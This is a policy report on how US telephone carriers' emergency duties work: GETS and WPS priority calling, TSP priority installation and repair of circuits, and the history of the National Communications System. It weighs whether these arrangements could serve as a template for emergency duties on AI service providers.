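# Telecommunications emergency duties as a template for AI service providers

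## Why phone carriers have emergency duties and AI providers mostly do not

In the United States, telephone and internet carriers follow emergency arrangements made in advance with the government. Officials and rescue workers get priority for their calls when a network is congested, and carriers repair certain circuits first. Carriers also report large outages to a federal regulator within hours and help one another after disasters. Under Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, the President may, in some emergencies, take control of carriers' facilities or close them.

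AI service providers have almost none of these duties. An AI service provider is any company that runs an AI model for others through an app or a programming interface, whether or not it built the model. Two events in 2026 exposed this gap. In June a government order took two models of the American company Anthropic offline, and in September several chatbots had overlapping outages. The telecommunications arrangements are the obvious place to look for a template because they deal with a similar problem, in which private companies own a service that the government and the public may badly need in a crisis.

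### Common carriers and the ban on preference

A common carrier is a company that offers transmission to the public for a fee and must by law serve users without unreasonable preference. Telephone companies are the standard example. In the US, section 202 of the Communications Act bans unreasonable preference, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes and enforces the rules for carriers.

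Taken literally, section 202's ban on preferring one customer to another causes problems in an emergency, because a bakery could complain if a carrier repaired a military base's line first. The FCC addressed this in 1988, when it created Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP), the program that ranks circuits for installation and repair. According to the 1988 order, quoted in the FCC's *Review of Rules and Requirements For Priority Services* (2022), the "essential purpose" of TSP was to set standards that let carriers honour priority requests without breaking section 202. TSP therefore protects carriers from such complaints as well as requiring them to put some circuits first. The same concern led the FCC to write rules for priority mobile calls in 2000.

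The FCC's *Review of Rules and Requirements For Priority Services* (2020) repeats a corollary of the 1988 order. A private service, meaning one that no common carrier offers, is not subject to the Act's ban on unreasonable preference and so does not need TSP's protection. AI companies are, for the moment, in roughly that position. They already sell faster or larger service to customers who pay more, and no common-carriage rule stops them. Half of the original case for priority rules is therefore missing, because an AI provider does not need permission to put a fire department first. A government would still have to justify requiring it to do so.

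Users are entitled to priority for national security and emergency preparedness, or NS/EP (FCC rules spell it NSEP). Under the FCC's definition, a service qualifies if people use it to stay ready for, or to manage, an event that harms or could harm the population, damages property, or threatens the country's NS/EP posture. The event may be "local, national, or international", so the definition covers a county hospital in a flood as well as a missile command. The last part of the definition is circular, and the whole definition is so broad that someone has to ration priority among the users who qualify.

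### From the missile crisis to the break-up of AT&T

The US government began with its own networks. On October 26, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles. His message took twelve hours to arrive, according to an official anniversary history by the National Communications System (1998), and the United States was by then hours from deciding on an air strike and invasion. President Kennedy ordered an inquiry, and on its advice he established the National Communications System (NCS) on August 21, 1963, to link the networks of six federal agencies into a system that could survive an attack.

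The National Communications System never became a single system. The founding memorandum, *Establishment of the National Communications System*, left the system's full definition to later design studies, and the agencies could not agree on one. The Defense Department refused to commit in advance to any plan that gave circuits to other agencies. In 1969 the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, found that the government was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on the component networks with little effective central direction. In 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird gave up on a single system and settled for interoperability, meaning separate networks that could work together.

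According to the NCS history, AT&T's Bell System acted as the government's de facto system manager. When the Justice Department sued in 1974 to break up AT&T, the manager of the NCS opposed the suit, arguing that it would fragment the national network. A 1980 NCS study confirmed that the government relied overwhelmingly on commercial carriers and that these carriers were vulnerable to a range of disruptions. The court judgment splitting up AT&T came in January 1982 and allowed two years to carry it out.

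The present system dates largely from the years around the break-up. In September 1982 President Reagan created the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a body of up to thirty industry leaders. Its later review, NSTAC (2004), lists the AT&T divestiture and the government's growing reliance on commercial communications among the reasons for creating the committee. On April 3, 1984 Reagan signed *Executive Order 12472* (White House, 1984), which reorganized the NCS, gave it a standing coordinating centre shared with industry, and had the Attorney General check joint plans against the antitrust laws. NCS membership grew from six agencies to 22, according to the National Communications System's *Program Information*. TSP followed in 1988.

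Carriers thus acquired many of their present duties after the government's exclusive agreement with AT&T, a near-monopoly, had ended. The AI industry has had no comparable monopoly. Rival companies serve both the public and the government, and none has managed the whole system as AT&T did. In that respect, the government's position in 2026 is closer to its position in 1984 than in 1963.

### Who does what now

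President Obama replaced the 1984 order on July 6, 2012 with Executive Order 13618, published in the Federal Register as *Assignment of National Security and Emergency Preparedness Communications Functions* (2012). The new order dissolved the NCS, and most of its work passed to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, now runs the priority programs. It checks who qualifies and issues the codes that organisations give to their carriers.

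The 2012 order makes DHS the federal lead for restoring communications in order of priority, including when priorities conflict. The Defense Department is responsible for presidential and nuclear command communications, and the White House handles any dispute between it and DHS over whose needs come first. The FCC makes rules for carriers, investigates violations, and passes outage information to DHS. This arrangement requires both an agency that chooses the priority users and an agency with power over the carriers. CISA could in principle list emergency users of AI, but no federal agency has the authority over AI providers that the FCC has over carriers.

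Later orders have changed the 2012 order, Executive Order 13618, and made it subject to review. President Trump amended it in December 2020 through the White House's *Governance and Integration of Federal Mission Resilience*, which delegated some Section 706 powers to the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy and moved the work of the order's coordinating committee to a new one. President Biden revoked most of Trump's order on January 19, 2025, but he kept the section amending the 2012 order and substituted another committee (White House, 2025). Two months later, Trump signed the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, which gave his national security adviser 180 days to review a list of continuity policies, the first of which is the 2012 order.

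Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Executive Order & Presidential Actions Hub*, the law firm's running list, which reaches October 2026, shows no replacement among its technology orders. The order most likely stands as amended, but this evidence is weak because presidents also make continuity policy through national security memoranda, which need not be public.

### How an AI service answers a request

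A telephone call needs a path between two people. An AI request needs a path too, and then a computation at the far end.

A person sends a request by typing into an app, and software, such as a hospital's records system, sends one through a programming interface. The request travels over ordinary carriers' lines to the provider's front-end servers, which check which account sent it, whether that account has used up its allowance and, often, whether the content breaks the provider's rules. A scheduler then passes the request to a group of chips that holds a copy of the model and has spare capacity. The chips run the model again for each short piece of the answer, and the provider streams the pieces back. Inference capacity is the computing power available for this work, as distinct from the power used to train the model.

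Several companies may have a hand in one answer, and a fault or a government order can strike at any of their layers.

| Layer | Who usually runs it | Effect of a failure | What an order could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| App or customer's software | The model company, or a business that builds on its model | Users of that product lose service; others may still reach the model | Block one product or some of its users |
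| Network | Telephone and internet carriers | Requests never arrive, though the model works | Direct the carrier |
| Accounts and scheduling | The AI service provider | Users cannot log in, or their requests wait or fail | Cut off some accounts, or put others first |
| Model | The company that built it, or another that runs a copy | Every product that relies on the model stops or gets worse | Withdraw one model and leave the rest |
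| Data centre and chips | The provider or a cloud company | Many models and unrelated services may stop together | Close a site, or claim its capacity |

Existing emergency duties cover this chain only as far as the network. The current TSP rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 64*, cover internet-based voice, data and video services as well as older telephone circuits. An eligible hospital could get priority repair for the line that carries its AI requests. That priority does not extend to the data centre, where the hospital's requests wait with everyone else's unless it has bought better service. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security and Emergency Preparedness Communications*, a summary of the 2012 order, lists a wide range of NS/EP communications systems, from landlines and satellites to cable television and the internet. All of them move or broadcast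 messages, unlike an AI model, which composes the reply.

Policy distinguishes less firmly between phone carriers and AI providers than it once did. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral, grouped data centres with telecommunications networks and space-based systems when he asked how well DHS supports the companies that run them.

### How far people and agencies rely on it

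OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. According to Greenberg Traurig's summary, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, speeds up the adoption of AI across the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies and expands their partnerships with private AI firms.

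These figures show wide use and, for the military, a small number of suppliers. Dependence is harder to show, because that requires knowing what people do when the service stops. A student can wait an hour, while a dispatcher whose software calls a model in the background may have a manual procedure, or may not know that the software uses a model.

The FCC reported in 2022 that the Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) program covered about 365,000 active circuits at more than 2,000 organisations. Each circuit has a priority level that somebody requested and the government assigned. Anyone proposing a priority scheme for AI would first have to compile a similar register of particular uses, agency by agency and hospital by hospital. Totals of users and contract values would not be enough.

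### Five questions for any emergency duty

Some emergency duties begin with a declared disaster or an outage of a certain size, while others always apply. CISA (2024) describes Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) as always in effect and not contingent on disasters. The choice of trigger matters for AI because a provider can run short of inference capacity on an ordinary weekday, when a new product proves popular, and a duty triggered only by disasters would not cover that shortage.

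An emergency duty must specify who is entitled to priority service and who must provide it. The early history of circuit priorities shows how entitlement can grow too broad. During the 1960s, federal agencies assigned restoration priorities to their own circuits, and the National Communications System (NCS) reviewed them afterwards. By 1969, according to the NCS, 37,800 circuits had protected status, 42 percent of all the government's circuits. Once the NCS began to certify each priority before it took effect, the number fell to 22,500 within a year, and by the end of 1980 the share was just under 10 percent. Applicants will always think their own line essential, and the pool of possible applicants is now larger, since CISA's *Priority Services Eligibility* (2023) treats the nation's critical infrastructure sectors as essential. Deciding who must provide the service is harder for AI than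 for telephones, because the duty could fall on the company whose name is on the app, the one that built the model, or the one that owns the chips, and each controls a different part of the service.

The FCC's reporting rules measure outages in users and minutes, which works fairly well when a line is either up or down. An AI service can partly fail in more ways. It may answer slowly, turn requests away, or hand them to a weaker model, and the user may not notice the switch to a weaker model. Requests also differ in how long they occupy the chips, from seconds for a short question to hours for some long programming tasks.

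Carriers' emergency duties take three legal forms. FCC rules make Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) mandatory for common carriers. Wireless Priority Service (WPS), for mobile calls, is optional, but a carrier that offers it must follow the FCC's rules. The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS), for landline calls, rests only on contracts with DHS. Most of what exists for AI providers is less binding than any of these. Greenberg Traurig's summary of an executive order of June 2, 2026 mentions voluntary security frameworks for the most advanced models. *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance on Outage Communications* (Edwards, 2026) describes advice that CISA, the FBI and foreign agencies issued in September 2026 to help service providers communicate during outages. The GETS contract is the easiest of the three carrier models to copy, since a government that buys AI services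 can write priority into the purchase.

The government does not charge for Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP), but carriers generally charge the user a setup fee and, for restoration priority, a monthly fee. The organisation that wants priority therefore bears the cost, which gives it some reason not to register lines it can do without. Section 202 of the Communications Act protects other customers by letting carriers depart from equal treatment only where that is reasonable, and the priority rules set out when it is. AI customers have no such protection, so copying only the priority duty from telephone law would require AI providers to favour some customers without any general rule against unreasonable discrimination.

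## Priority calls on congested networks

Carriers build telephone networks for an ordinary peak. In eWeek's *Can You Hear Me When It Counts?*, the director of GETS, the priority program for landline calls, said networks are designed for 99 percent of calls to succeed in the busiest hour of the busiest day of the year, but that the rate can drop to 10 percent in a national emergency. The drop comes mostly from the surge in calls. GAO's *Emergency Communications* (2009), a review by Congress's auditor, reports that the public network can receive up to ten times its normal number of calls during a disaster, and that about nine in ten ordinary calls fail when congestion is high.

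Mobile networks have an extra bottleneck because a phone needs a radio channel from a nearby base station before it can place a call, and each station has few channels. Zhou and Beard, two engineers who model priority schemes, take about 50 per station as typical. On September 11, 2001, people around Washington, New York and New Jersey made two to ten times as many calls between 9 a.m. and noon as on an average Tuesday. The attacks had also damaged or destroyed more than 20 base stations in New York, which left fewer channels for those calls. Even when a caller gets a channel, the call can still fail if the circuits between exchanges are full or the cell at the other end is crowded.

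### A GETS call and a WPS call

Suppose a county health officer needs to reach a hospital after an earthquake. To use GETS, she dials its access number, which has its own area code, from a desk phone, payphone or mobile. At the tone, she enters the personal identification number (PIN) from her GETS card and then the hospital's number. A valid PIN marks the call for priority treatment. If the lines ahead are full, the call can wait up to 30 seconds for one to clear. Switches can also route it around the blocked part of the network or pass it to a second or third carrier. GETS does not work for toll-free numbers.

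Wireless Priority Service (WPS) gives calls priority for radio channels. The White House ordered it after September 11, and according to CISA (2023) it was first deployed in Salt Lake City for the Winter Olympics of February 2002. The health officer dials *272 and then the hospital's number on a phone that her carrier has enrolled. The prefix marks the call as a priority call. If every channel in her area is busy, the mobile switching centre holds the call for up to 28 seconds while it waits for a free one. Queued calls go through in order of rank, then of arrival.

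WPS has five priority levels. The President, members of Congress, governors and mayors are in the first, and people managing long-term disaster recovery are in the fifth. DHS places hospital staff in the third, alongside police and fire commanders. Callers at every level go ahead of ordinary callers. According to CISA's *Wireless Priority Service (WPS)*, carriers use the levels to rank priority callers against one another only in extreme congestion.

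The request for a channel can itself get lost, because a phone has to exchange signals with the network before it gets one. *DHS-OEC Next Generation Networks*, a project summary from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two remedies on 4G networks. The phone's request can include an establishment cause, a code that gives the reason for connecting, and the message alerting the phone at the other end can be given paging priority. In its 2022 order, the FCC expressly allowed such priority signalling, which some carriers already offered. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which had petitioned for the change on behalf of DHS, cited the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing among the events that showed the need for it.

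WPS secures a channel but cannot guarantee the rest of the call's path, so it works best with GETS. CISA now offers an app that starts both. Before the 2009 presidential inauguration, the National Communications System's *GETS, WPS Subscriber Advisory for Inaugural Weekend* reminded users to wait 30 seconds before deciding that a WPS call had failed. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Reminds Enrolled Users* (2026), a notice for Super Typhoon Bavi, includes similar advice about silence after dialling and tells users not to dial 911 through either service.

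### Sharing free channels with the public

The FCC's rules of 2000 required carriers to keep "a reasonable amount" of spectrum available for public use at all times. Zhou and Beard, citing a 2002 study by the firm Nyquetek, report that the government and the carriers agreed to keep at least 75 percent of channel capacity for the public. When priority and public callers are both waiting, priority callers can therefore expect about one freed channel in four.

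If all C channels in a cell are busy and each call ends at a rate of μ per minute, then Cμ channels come free each minute. Priority callers get a share P of them, or PCμ. For example, a cell with 50 channels and an average call of two minutes (μ = 1/2) frees 25 channels a minute, of which about six go to priority callers. A WPS call may wait 28 seconds, and in that time priority callers get about three channels. If a fire chief's call had ten priority calls ahead of it, it would probably time out.

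The reservation exists because a commercial mobile network must keep serving its ordinary customers, who have urgent calls of their own in a disaster. There are also many potential priority callers. In 2009 the National Communications System estimated that between 2 and 10 million people had critical emergency functions, and a few dozen of them in one cell could occupy every channel.

Carriers could instead set aside fixed channels for officials, but Zhou and Beard object that these would sit idle whenever few officials called, even though capacity was at its scarcest. A shared queue avoids this. They propose a flexible version in which P starts at 1, so that priority callers get every freed channel while they are few. The operator lowers P only when priority traffic passes a threshold and begins to reduce the public's share. This seems better than always giving priority callers one freed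 channel in four, since the public loses little capacity when only two or three officials are calling.

### Interrupting calls, and priority for data

Preemption, or taking capacity from one user to serve a higher-ranked one, would spare the fire chief her wait but drop someone else's call. Zhou and Beard note that mobile engineers commonly treat cutting off a call in progress as much worse than refusing a new one. The FCC's original rules described WPS as a service that did not preempt calls in progress. NTIA asked the FCC to allow preemption for voice calls at the two highest priority levels. In 2022 the FCC permitted it at all five, with an exception for 911 calls. It also permitted degradation, which lowers the quality of someone else's connection instead of ending it. Carriers do not have to do either, and the FCC left the details to their contracts with DHS.

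In August 2026, the copy of the rules that CustomsMobile publishes still allowed WPS calls to preempt calls in progress. However, CISA (2024), the agency that runs WPS, told prospective users that WPS calls neither do this nor deny the public use of the network, and its web page says the same. First responders who want preemption can get it from FirstNet, a separate public-safety network to which the WPS rules do not apply. According to RCR Wireless News' *NTIA asks FCC to update Wireless Priority Service*, AT&T, which partners with FirstNet, has emphasised preemption since the network's launch.

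The 2022 order also settled a dispute over data. The old rules dealt only with voice calls, which DHS took to mean that carriers could not offer priority for data, video or voice calls over internet protocol (IP). The FCC thought that carriers had always been free to do so, but it wrote the permission into the rules to remove the doubt. It did this partly because carriers are replacing the circuit-based networks on which the priority features depended, and some of those features might eventually stop working. Priority for data remains voluntary, however, and CISA's web page still describes WPS as priority calling.

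A carrier may now give priority to a paramedic's data connection, including any request she sends to an AI model. Like priority repair, this priority applies only on the carrier's own network.

### Who gets priority and who pays

People who work for government at any level, a private company or a non-profit organisation can qualify for both services if they have essential duties in national security, economic security, or public health and safety. CISA's examples range from chief executives to field technicians. The WPS rules used to refer to "key personnel" and people in "leadership positions", but the FCC removed those limits in 2022 and opened WPS to organisations in all federally listed critical infrastructure sectors. Those sectors include information technology, so the engineers who keep a large AI service running could plausibly qualify.

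Each organisation names a contact who decides which of its staff need the priority service and confirms the list every year. GAO checked this process by looking up 15 recently departed heads of federal agencies and found that four still had active accounts. Fraud has been rare. All 45 suspicious cases in 2008 turned out to be legitimate calls, typically tests or exercises.

Cost once kept many people out of WPS. In 2009 a user paid up to $10 to activate a phone, $4.50 a month and 75 cents a minute, while GETS had no sign-up fee and cost 7 to 10 cents a minute. Forty-three governors had GETS and only eight had WPS. Ohio's emergency management agency told GAO that it considered WPS more useful than GETS but could not afford it. CISA now lists no charge for enrolling in WPS or using it, though users still pay for the phone and its ordinary plan. DHS manages the service through contracts and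 reimbursement.

The latest official enrolment figures, from the FCC's 2022 order, are more than 606,000 WPS users and more than 330,600 GETS cardholders, up from 92,820 and 227,614 in April 2009. The end of the fees probably explains some of the sixfold growth in WPS, though people were also giving up desk phones then. WPS is optional for carriers, but all the nationwide mobile carriers and several regional ones offer it.

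### Completion rates in real emergencies

GAO published detailed counts for events up to 2009. It counts a call as completed if the other person answers, the phone rings unanswered, or the caller hears a busy signal from the number dialled. A high completion rate therefore means that calls crossed the network, even if nobody spoke. A 2008 White House performance measure is worded more strictly, as the probability that a user can "communicate with the intended user". On a normal day, 99 percent of ordinary calls complete by GAO's definition, and the target for priority calls in an emergency is 90 percent.

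| Event | GETS calls attempted | GETS completion rate | WPS calls attempted | WPS completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | 429 | 68% | No service yet | – |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | 19,071 | 95% | No service yet | – |
| Northeastern blackout, 2003 | 1,087 | 92% | 116 | 82% |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | 28,556 | 95% | 3,784 | 89% |
| Hurricane Ike, 2008 | 17,525 | 99% | 7,231 | 95% |
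| Presidential inauguration, 2009 | 4,032 | 99% | 1,615 | 65% |

These results are good compared with ordinary calls, of which one in ten gets through a highly congested network. But the comparison is imprecise because the totals include quieter hours and days. GAO's table for September 11 covers the period to September 27, and about four-fifths of the calls came after the first three days. The completion rate during those three days was 89 percent, just under the target. The later calls raised the overall rate to the 95 percent that officials usually quote.

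The inauguration is the most revealing case for WPS because no disaster had damaged the network. About two million people came to Washington, and carriers brought in mobile equipment to add capacity. Still, only 60 percent of the 658 WPS calls made on inauguration day were completed. GAO does not break down the failures, but the limit on priority callers' share of channels may have contributed, since many officials were presumably using the same few cells. GETS completed 99 percent of calls over the inauguration period, which suggests that the problem was mainly in the radio link.

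Newer evidence is more limited. CISA (2017) reported that GETS completed 100 percent of more than 2,300 calls during Hurricane Matthew in 2016. CISA's web page lists a 95 percent success rate for WPS but doesn't name an event or a number of calls. NTIA asked the FCC to make carriers file data on WPS usage and performance with DHS, which already collects such data from them. The FCC declined in 2022, after carriers argued that the requirement would duplicate existing reports and that contracts could cover the matter.

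### When the network is down

Priority moves a caller up the queue on a working network, but it cannot help someone whose base station has lost power or whose exchange is flooded. *Wireless Priority Service* (2017), from the DHS Office of Emergency Communications, describes WPS as giving users a better chance of completing a call only on "an operational cellular network".

Hurricane Katrina cut off more than 3 million telephone customers and damaged about 1,500 cellular sites. According to the National Communications System, damaged infrastructure, rather than congestion, caused most of the failed GETS and WPS calls during Katrina and Hurricane Rita a month later. The published rates may understate the problem, since a phone with no signal cannot register a call attempt.

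Satellite phones were the obvious way around a broken network, as satellite service had appeared to suffer the least disruption in 2005. In December 2007 the National Communications System began a $1.9 million pilot to put satellite phones in up to 65 emergency operations centres. GAO found that the agency had no documented method for judging the results, and the agency ended the pilot in May 2009. DHS replied that other, readily available technologies could meet the need. The government relies on Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) rankings to determine which damaged lines are repaired first.

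## Priority installation and repair of circuits

A circuit is a complete path between two or more points, such as the line from a 911 call centre to the telephone exchange. GETS and WPS help a particular caller, whereas Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) gives a priority level to the circuit itself, whoever is using it. According to CISA's *Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) Service Vendor Guide* (2025), a handbook for carriers, a circuit must have its repair priority before it fails, so a hospital that applies after a flood has cut its line is too late.

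The scheme before TSP covered only repairs to private lines between cities, as the National Communications System pointed out in the petition that led to the FCC's 1988 order. TSP added installation, which matters when responders need a line where none exists, for example at a temporary command post. Installation priority is only for new needs. The Last Mile Bandwidth Task Force (2002) noted that agencies could not use it to move existing services from an old government contract to its replacement.

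### How a circuit gets its level

Suppose a county hospital wants priority repair for the line to its ambulance dispatchers. Under the FCC's rules, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), an applicant outside the federal government needs a federal agency to sponsor it. The sponsor checks that the line serves a national security or emergency preparedness (NS/EP) purpose and sends the request to DHS with a recommendation. If no agency will sponsor the hospital, it can apply to DHS directly, but it must show that it asked an agency and explain why the agency refused.

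DHS assigns the level through a program office at CISA. The office tries to process repair requests within ten working days, although CISA's *Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) Frequently Asked Questions* allows it up to 30 days. The office then issues a 12-character authorization code specific to the circuit. In CISA's example, TSP0A2M6C-03, the first nine characters identify the assignment and the last two give its priority levels, 0 (none) for installation and 3 for repair.

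The hospital has to give this code to its carrier in a service order, because CISA does not send it. The carrier records the code, passes it to any subcontractor that supplies part of the line, and confirms the details to CISA within 45 days. If the hospital changes carriers, it has to cancel the code and request a new one.

The hospital also pays the carrier's setup and monthly fees for each circuit. Carriers may charge extra for the installation or repair itself and for removing a priority. There is no standard price because each carrier sets its rates in contracts or in tariffs, the price schedules it files with regulators.

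TSP does not cover the hospital's own telephones and internal wiring, so the hospital needs separate repair contracts for them. The priority level it can request depends partly on how well it supports this equipment, for instance by keeping spares, presumably because a quick repair to the line achieves little if the hospital's telephone system is broken.

The hospital has 30 days to appeal its level to DHS, and another 30 days after DHS's decision to appeal to the FCC. It must also justify the priority again every three years. Under the FCC's rules, the assignment otherwise ends, but CISA tells users that an "expired" code stays valid until it is revoked. The carriers' guide describes a procedure between the two, in which CISA sends a notice, a reminder 30 days later and then a letter to the head of the organisation. If nobody answers, CISA can tell the carrier to remove the priority. This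 leniency protects a hospital that misses a letter, but it leaves some disused priorities in place.

### What the levels mean

Installation and repair each have five ordinary priority levels, from 1 (the highest) to 5. The FCC's rules divide essential services into four categories, based on the circuit's purpose and how soon an interruption would do serious harm.

| Category | Examples of what the circuit supports | Interruption that would do serious harm | Normal levels |
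|---|---|---|---|
| National security leadership | Presidential communications, warning of a catastrophic attack | A few minutes | 1 |
| National security posture and attack warning | Military command, intelligence, diplomacy | A few minutes to one day | 2 to 5 |
| Public health, safety, and law and order | Police, hospitals, utilities, air traffic control | A few minutes to one day | 3 to 5 |
| Public welfare and the national economy | Banking, food distribution, control of environmental hazards | A few minutes to one day | 4 or 5 |

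The hospital can therefore normally expect level 3 at best, and a bank can expect level 4 at best. These levels apply in peacetime and crises, but DHS can assign different ones in advance for wartime and its aftermath.

The first category reflects the scheme's Cold War origins. The FCC limits it to services essential to national survival under nuclear attack and to the critical circuits carriers need to restore other priority services. The highest level is easier to get in WPS. A mayor has it there, but a mayor's office line would normally get TSP level 3 at best, or level 2 if it supported the federal government in a national emergency.

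Installation has an additional emergency level, E, for new circuits that users need as soon as possible, whatever the cost. A circuit can qualify if it serves a federal or state agency responding to a disaster that the President has declared, or if the head of a federal agency certifies it as critical to protecting life and property. Level E lapses after 30 days unless DHS extends it for another 30. A new emergency circuit that does not qualify for an ordinary repair level can receive repair level 5 for the same period, so that it still has priority if it fails.

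### Asking for a fast installation

Before requesting installation priority, a user must check that the carrier's normal process cannot meet the required date. A federal employee who works for the user's organisation, or acts on its behalf, must then invoke the priority by declaring it to the carrier and DHS. This invocation official must understand why the organisation needs the circuit and have authority to spend the money. A user who passes on an installation priority immediately becomes liable for the authorised cost of the faster work.

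Until 2022, the FCC's rules reserved this task for senior officials, such as agency heads, or people they had appointed in writing. NTIA's *Petition for Rulemaking*, filed on behalf of DHS in 2019, argued that busy senior officials delayed requests and often did not know what the circuit was for. The FCC agreed and dropped the seniority requirement.

A carrier that doubts whether an emergency order is genuine may check with CISA, but it must not delay the work while it does so. CISA still does not guarantee same-day installation, because the carrier may have too many other orders or its crew may be unable to reach the site.

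### What the carrier must do

When a carrier cannot do everything at once, CISA gives it a single order for repairs and installations:

1. repairs at level 1
2. emergency installations at level E
3. repairs at levels 2 to 5, in order
4. installations at levels 1 to 5, in order.

Circuits without a TSP level come last. The carrier's own control circuits, which its engineers use to run the network, come before all others because without them it may be unable to repair anything else. Control circuits that the carrier leases from another company don't get this priority, so it must apply for a TSP level for them.

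If two failed circuits have the same level, the carrier starts with the one it can restore sooner and should not normally abandon one repair to begin another at the same level. For levels 1 to 3, it must send crews outside business hours if necessary. For levels 4 and 5, it must do so only when the next business day is more than 24 hours away. For example, the carrier can leave a level 4 circuit that fails on a Tuesday night until Wednesday morning, but it cannot leave one that fails on a Friday night until Monday.

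The rules set no deadline in hours. They used to contain three different standards ("best efforts", "as soon as possible" and "as quickly as practicable"), which NTIA complained caused confusion and unrealistic expectations. In 2022 the FCC replaced all three with "promptly", which it defined as "without delay". The FCC intended carriers to act as fast as is reasonable in the circumstances, so users still cannot know in advance how long a repair will take. CISA's March 2025 guide still uses the three old phrases, but says that the FCC's rules prevail where the two differ.

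A carrier sometimes has to preempt another customer's working circuit to restore an important one. It must use spare capacity first. If there is none, it takes circuits with no TSP level, then those with a lower level than the circuit it is restoring, starting with the lowest. This sequence applies to all priority repairs and to emergency installations. For installations at levels 1 to 5, the carrier decides the sequence.

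The carrier does not need the other customer's consent, but it must do its best to tell them why it has taken the circuit and for how long. TSP preemption could leave a business without its line for days, whereas WPS preemption interrupts a call. *Telecommunications Service Priority*, a fact sheet from the industry advisory committee NSTAC, records the committee's view that the 1988 order gave carriers enough protection from liability. The committee also found that the order had not fully settled the legal consequences of preempting a service sold under a contract rather than a tariff.

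Carriers must always leave "a reasonable number" of public telephone services for the public. The rules set no figure, so each carrier uses its own judgment.

Finally, carriers must keep information about TSP circuits confidential. One circuit's entry reveals little, but NTIA warned that a large collection of them could endanger national security, since the program covers sites where agencies would continue to work in a crisis. It wanted the FCC to bar carriers from managing this data abroad. The FCC chose a more flexible rule requiring reasonable safeguards, partly because it thought access controls mattered more than server location. If someone tries to compel disclosure, the carrier must tell the FCC and DHS immediately and coordinate with them before releasing anything. In an emergency, it may instead notify them within 48 hours after the disclosure.

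### Example: a cut cable

In a hypothetical outage, a digger cuts a cable carrying four circuits: the carrier's own control circuit, a military command line at priority level 1, a hospital's dispatch line at level 3, and a furniture shop's line with no priority level. A nearby cable has only two spare circuits.

The carrier moves its control circuit to the first spare and the military line to the second. The hospital is next, but no spare capacity remains, so the carrier can preempt a circuit on the undamaged cable that has no TSP level, such as an insurance office's line. The office loses a working line because of damage elsewhere, and the carrier should tell it why and for how long. The furniture shop waits until a crew repairs the cut.

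Suppose instead that every working circuit on the second cable has a TSP level. The carrier can take a level 5 circuit for the hospital or, if there is none, a level 4 circuit. It cannot take another level 3 circuit, because the hospital's level is no higher. If all the working circuits are at levels 1 to 3, the hospital also has to wait for the cable repair, and its level 3 entitles it to a crew that night if one is necessary.

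A new order could also delay work on the hospital's line. If the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) requested a level E circuit on the same route that night, its installation would come after work on the military line and before work on the hospital's.

Once the crew reaches the cut, the priority levels matter less because repairing the cable may restore all four circuits together. The rules allow this even if the shop gets its line back before a higher-priority circuit elsewhere. When several cables are down, the carrier considers the levels of the circuits in each. According to CISA, a cable that carries level 1 and 2 circuits should be repaired before one that carries only levels 3 to 5. An ordinary customer can therefore get service back sooner by happening to share a cable with a high-priority customer.

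### Enrolment and use in disasters

TSP has grown quickly. NSTAC's fact sheets reported about 145,000 assignments in January 2008 and about 231,000 in January 2010. The FCC's 2022 figure was about 365,000, two and a half times the 2008 total. CISA says that only a small percentage of telecommunications services qualify.

The total does not show how many circuits are at each level. The breakdown matters because the levels give a carrier with a hundred broken level 3 circuits little guidance on which to repair first. In 2022 the FCC asked DHS to report each year on the proportion of services at each level and on any serious misuse.

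Evidence from disasters consists mostly of short official accounts. The National Communications System's annual report, *Fiscal Year 2001*, credits TSP with a "vital role" in bringing Wall Street back online after September 11. In a fact sheet on TSP, the National Communications System wrote that it handled hundreds of repair and installation requests during hurricane season. The most specific account is *Telecommunications Service Priority Program*, a notice from NPSTC, a public-safety communications council. It reports that TSP helped install more than 200 emergency circuits in 2012 to support relief work after Hurricane Sandy. The circuits were for more than ten organisations, including 911 call centres, FEMA, the Coast Guard and the Red Cross.

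These accounts show that organisations use TSP in disasters, but not how much time it saves. Measuring that would require comparing repair times for TSP circuits with those for similar circuits without a priority level. DHS wanted to make this comparison. In the 2019 petition, NTIA asked the FCC to require carriers to report installation and repair times in disaster areas, and noted that carriers' speed in meeting their TSP obligations varied widely.

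Most commenters opposed the proposal. Some argued that reporting would take staff away from disaster work, and others that the comparison was unlikely to be useful. The FCC declined to impose the requirement in 2022. It suggested DHS might get the data through contracts, although CISA had replied that it had no TSP contracts with carriers and no basis for making them. As a result, the evidence for TSP is weaker than the evidence for GETS and WPS, for which the government has at least published completion rates.

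### Mandatory for older voice lines, voluntary for data

Common carriers, and companies whose services connect to theirs, are required to offer TSP priority installation and repair only for circuit-switched voice, the traditional telephone service in which the network reserves a path for the whole call. Priority for data, video and IP voice is voluntary, but a company that offers it must follow the same TSP rules. The President could use war powers under Section 706 to extend the mandatory part to carriers that are not common carriers.

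CISA asked the FCC to make priority for data, video and IP voice mandatory for TSP providers. The FCC refused in 2022 because some providers might be unable to offer it for every IP service. It also lacked evidence on the costs and benefits for companies that are not common carriers, since its proposal had only discussed a voluntary scheme for them. These reasons for caution "at this time", as the FCC put it, leave room for a later change.

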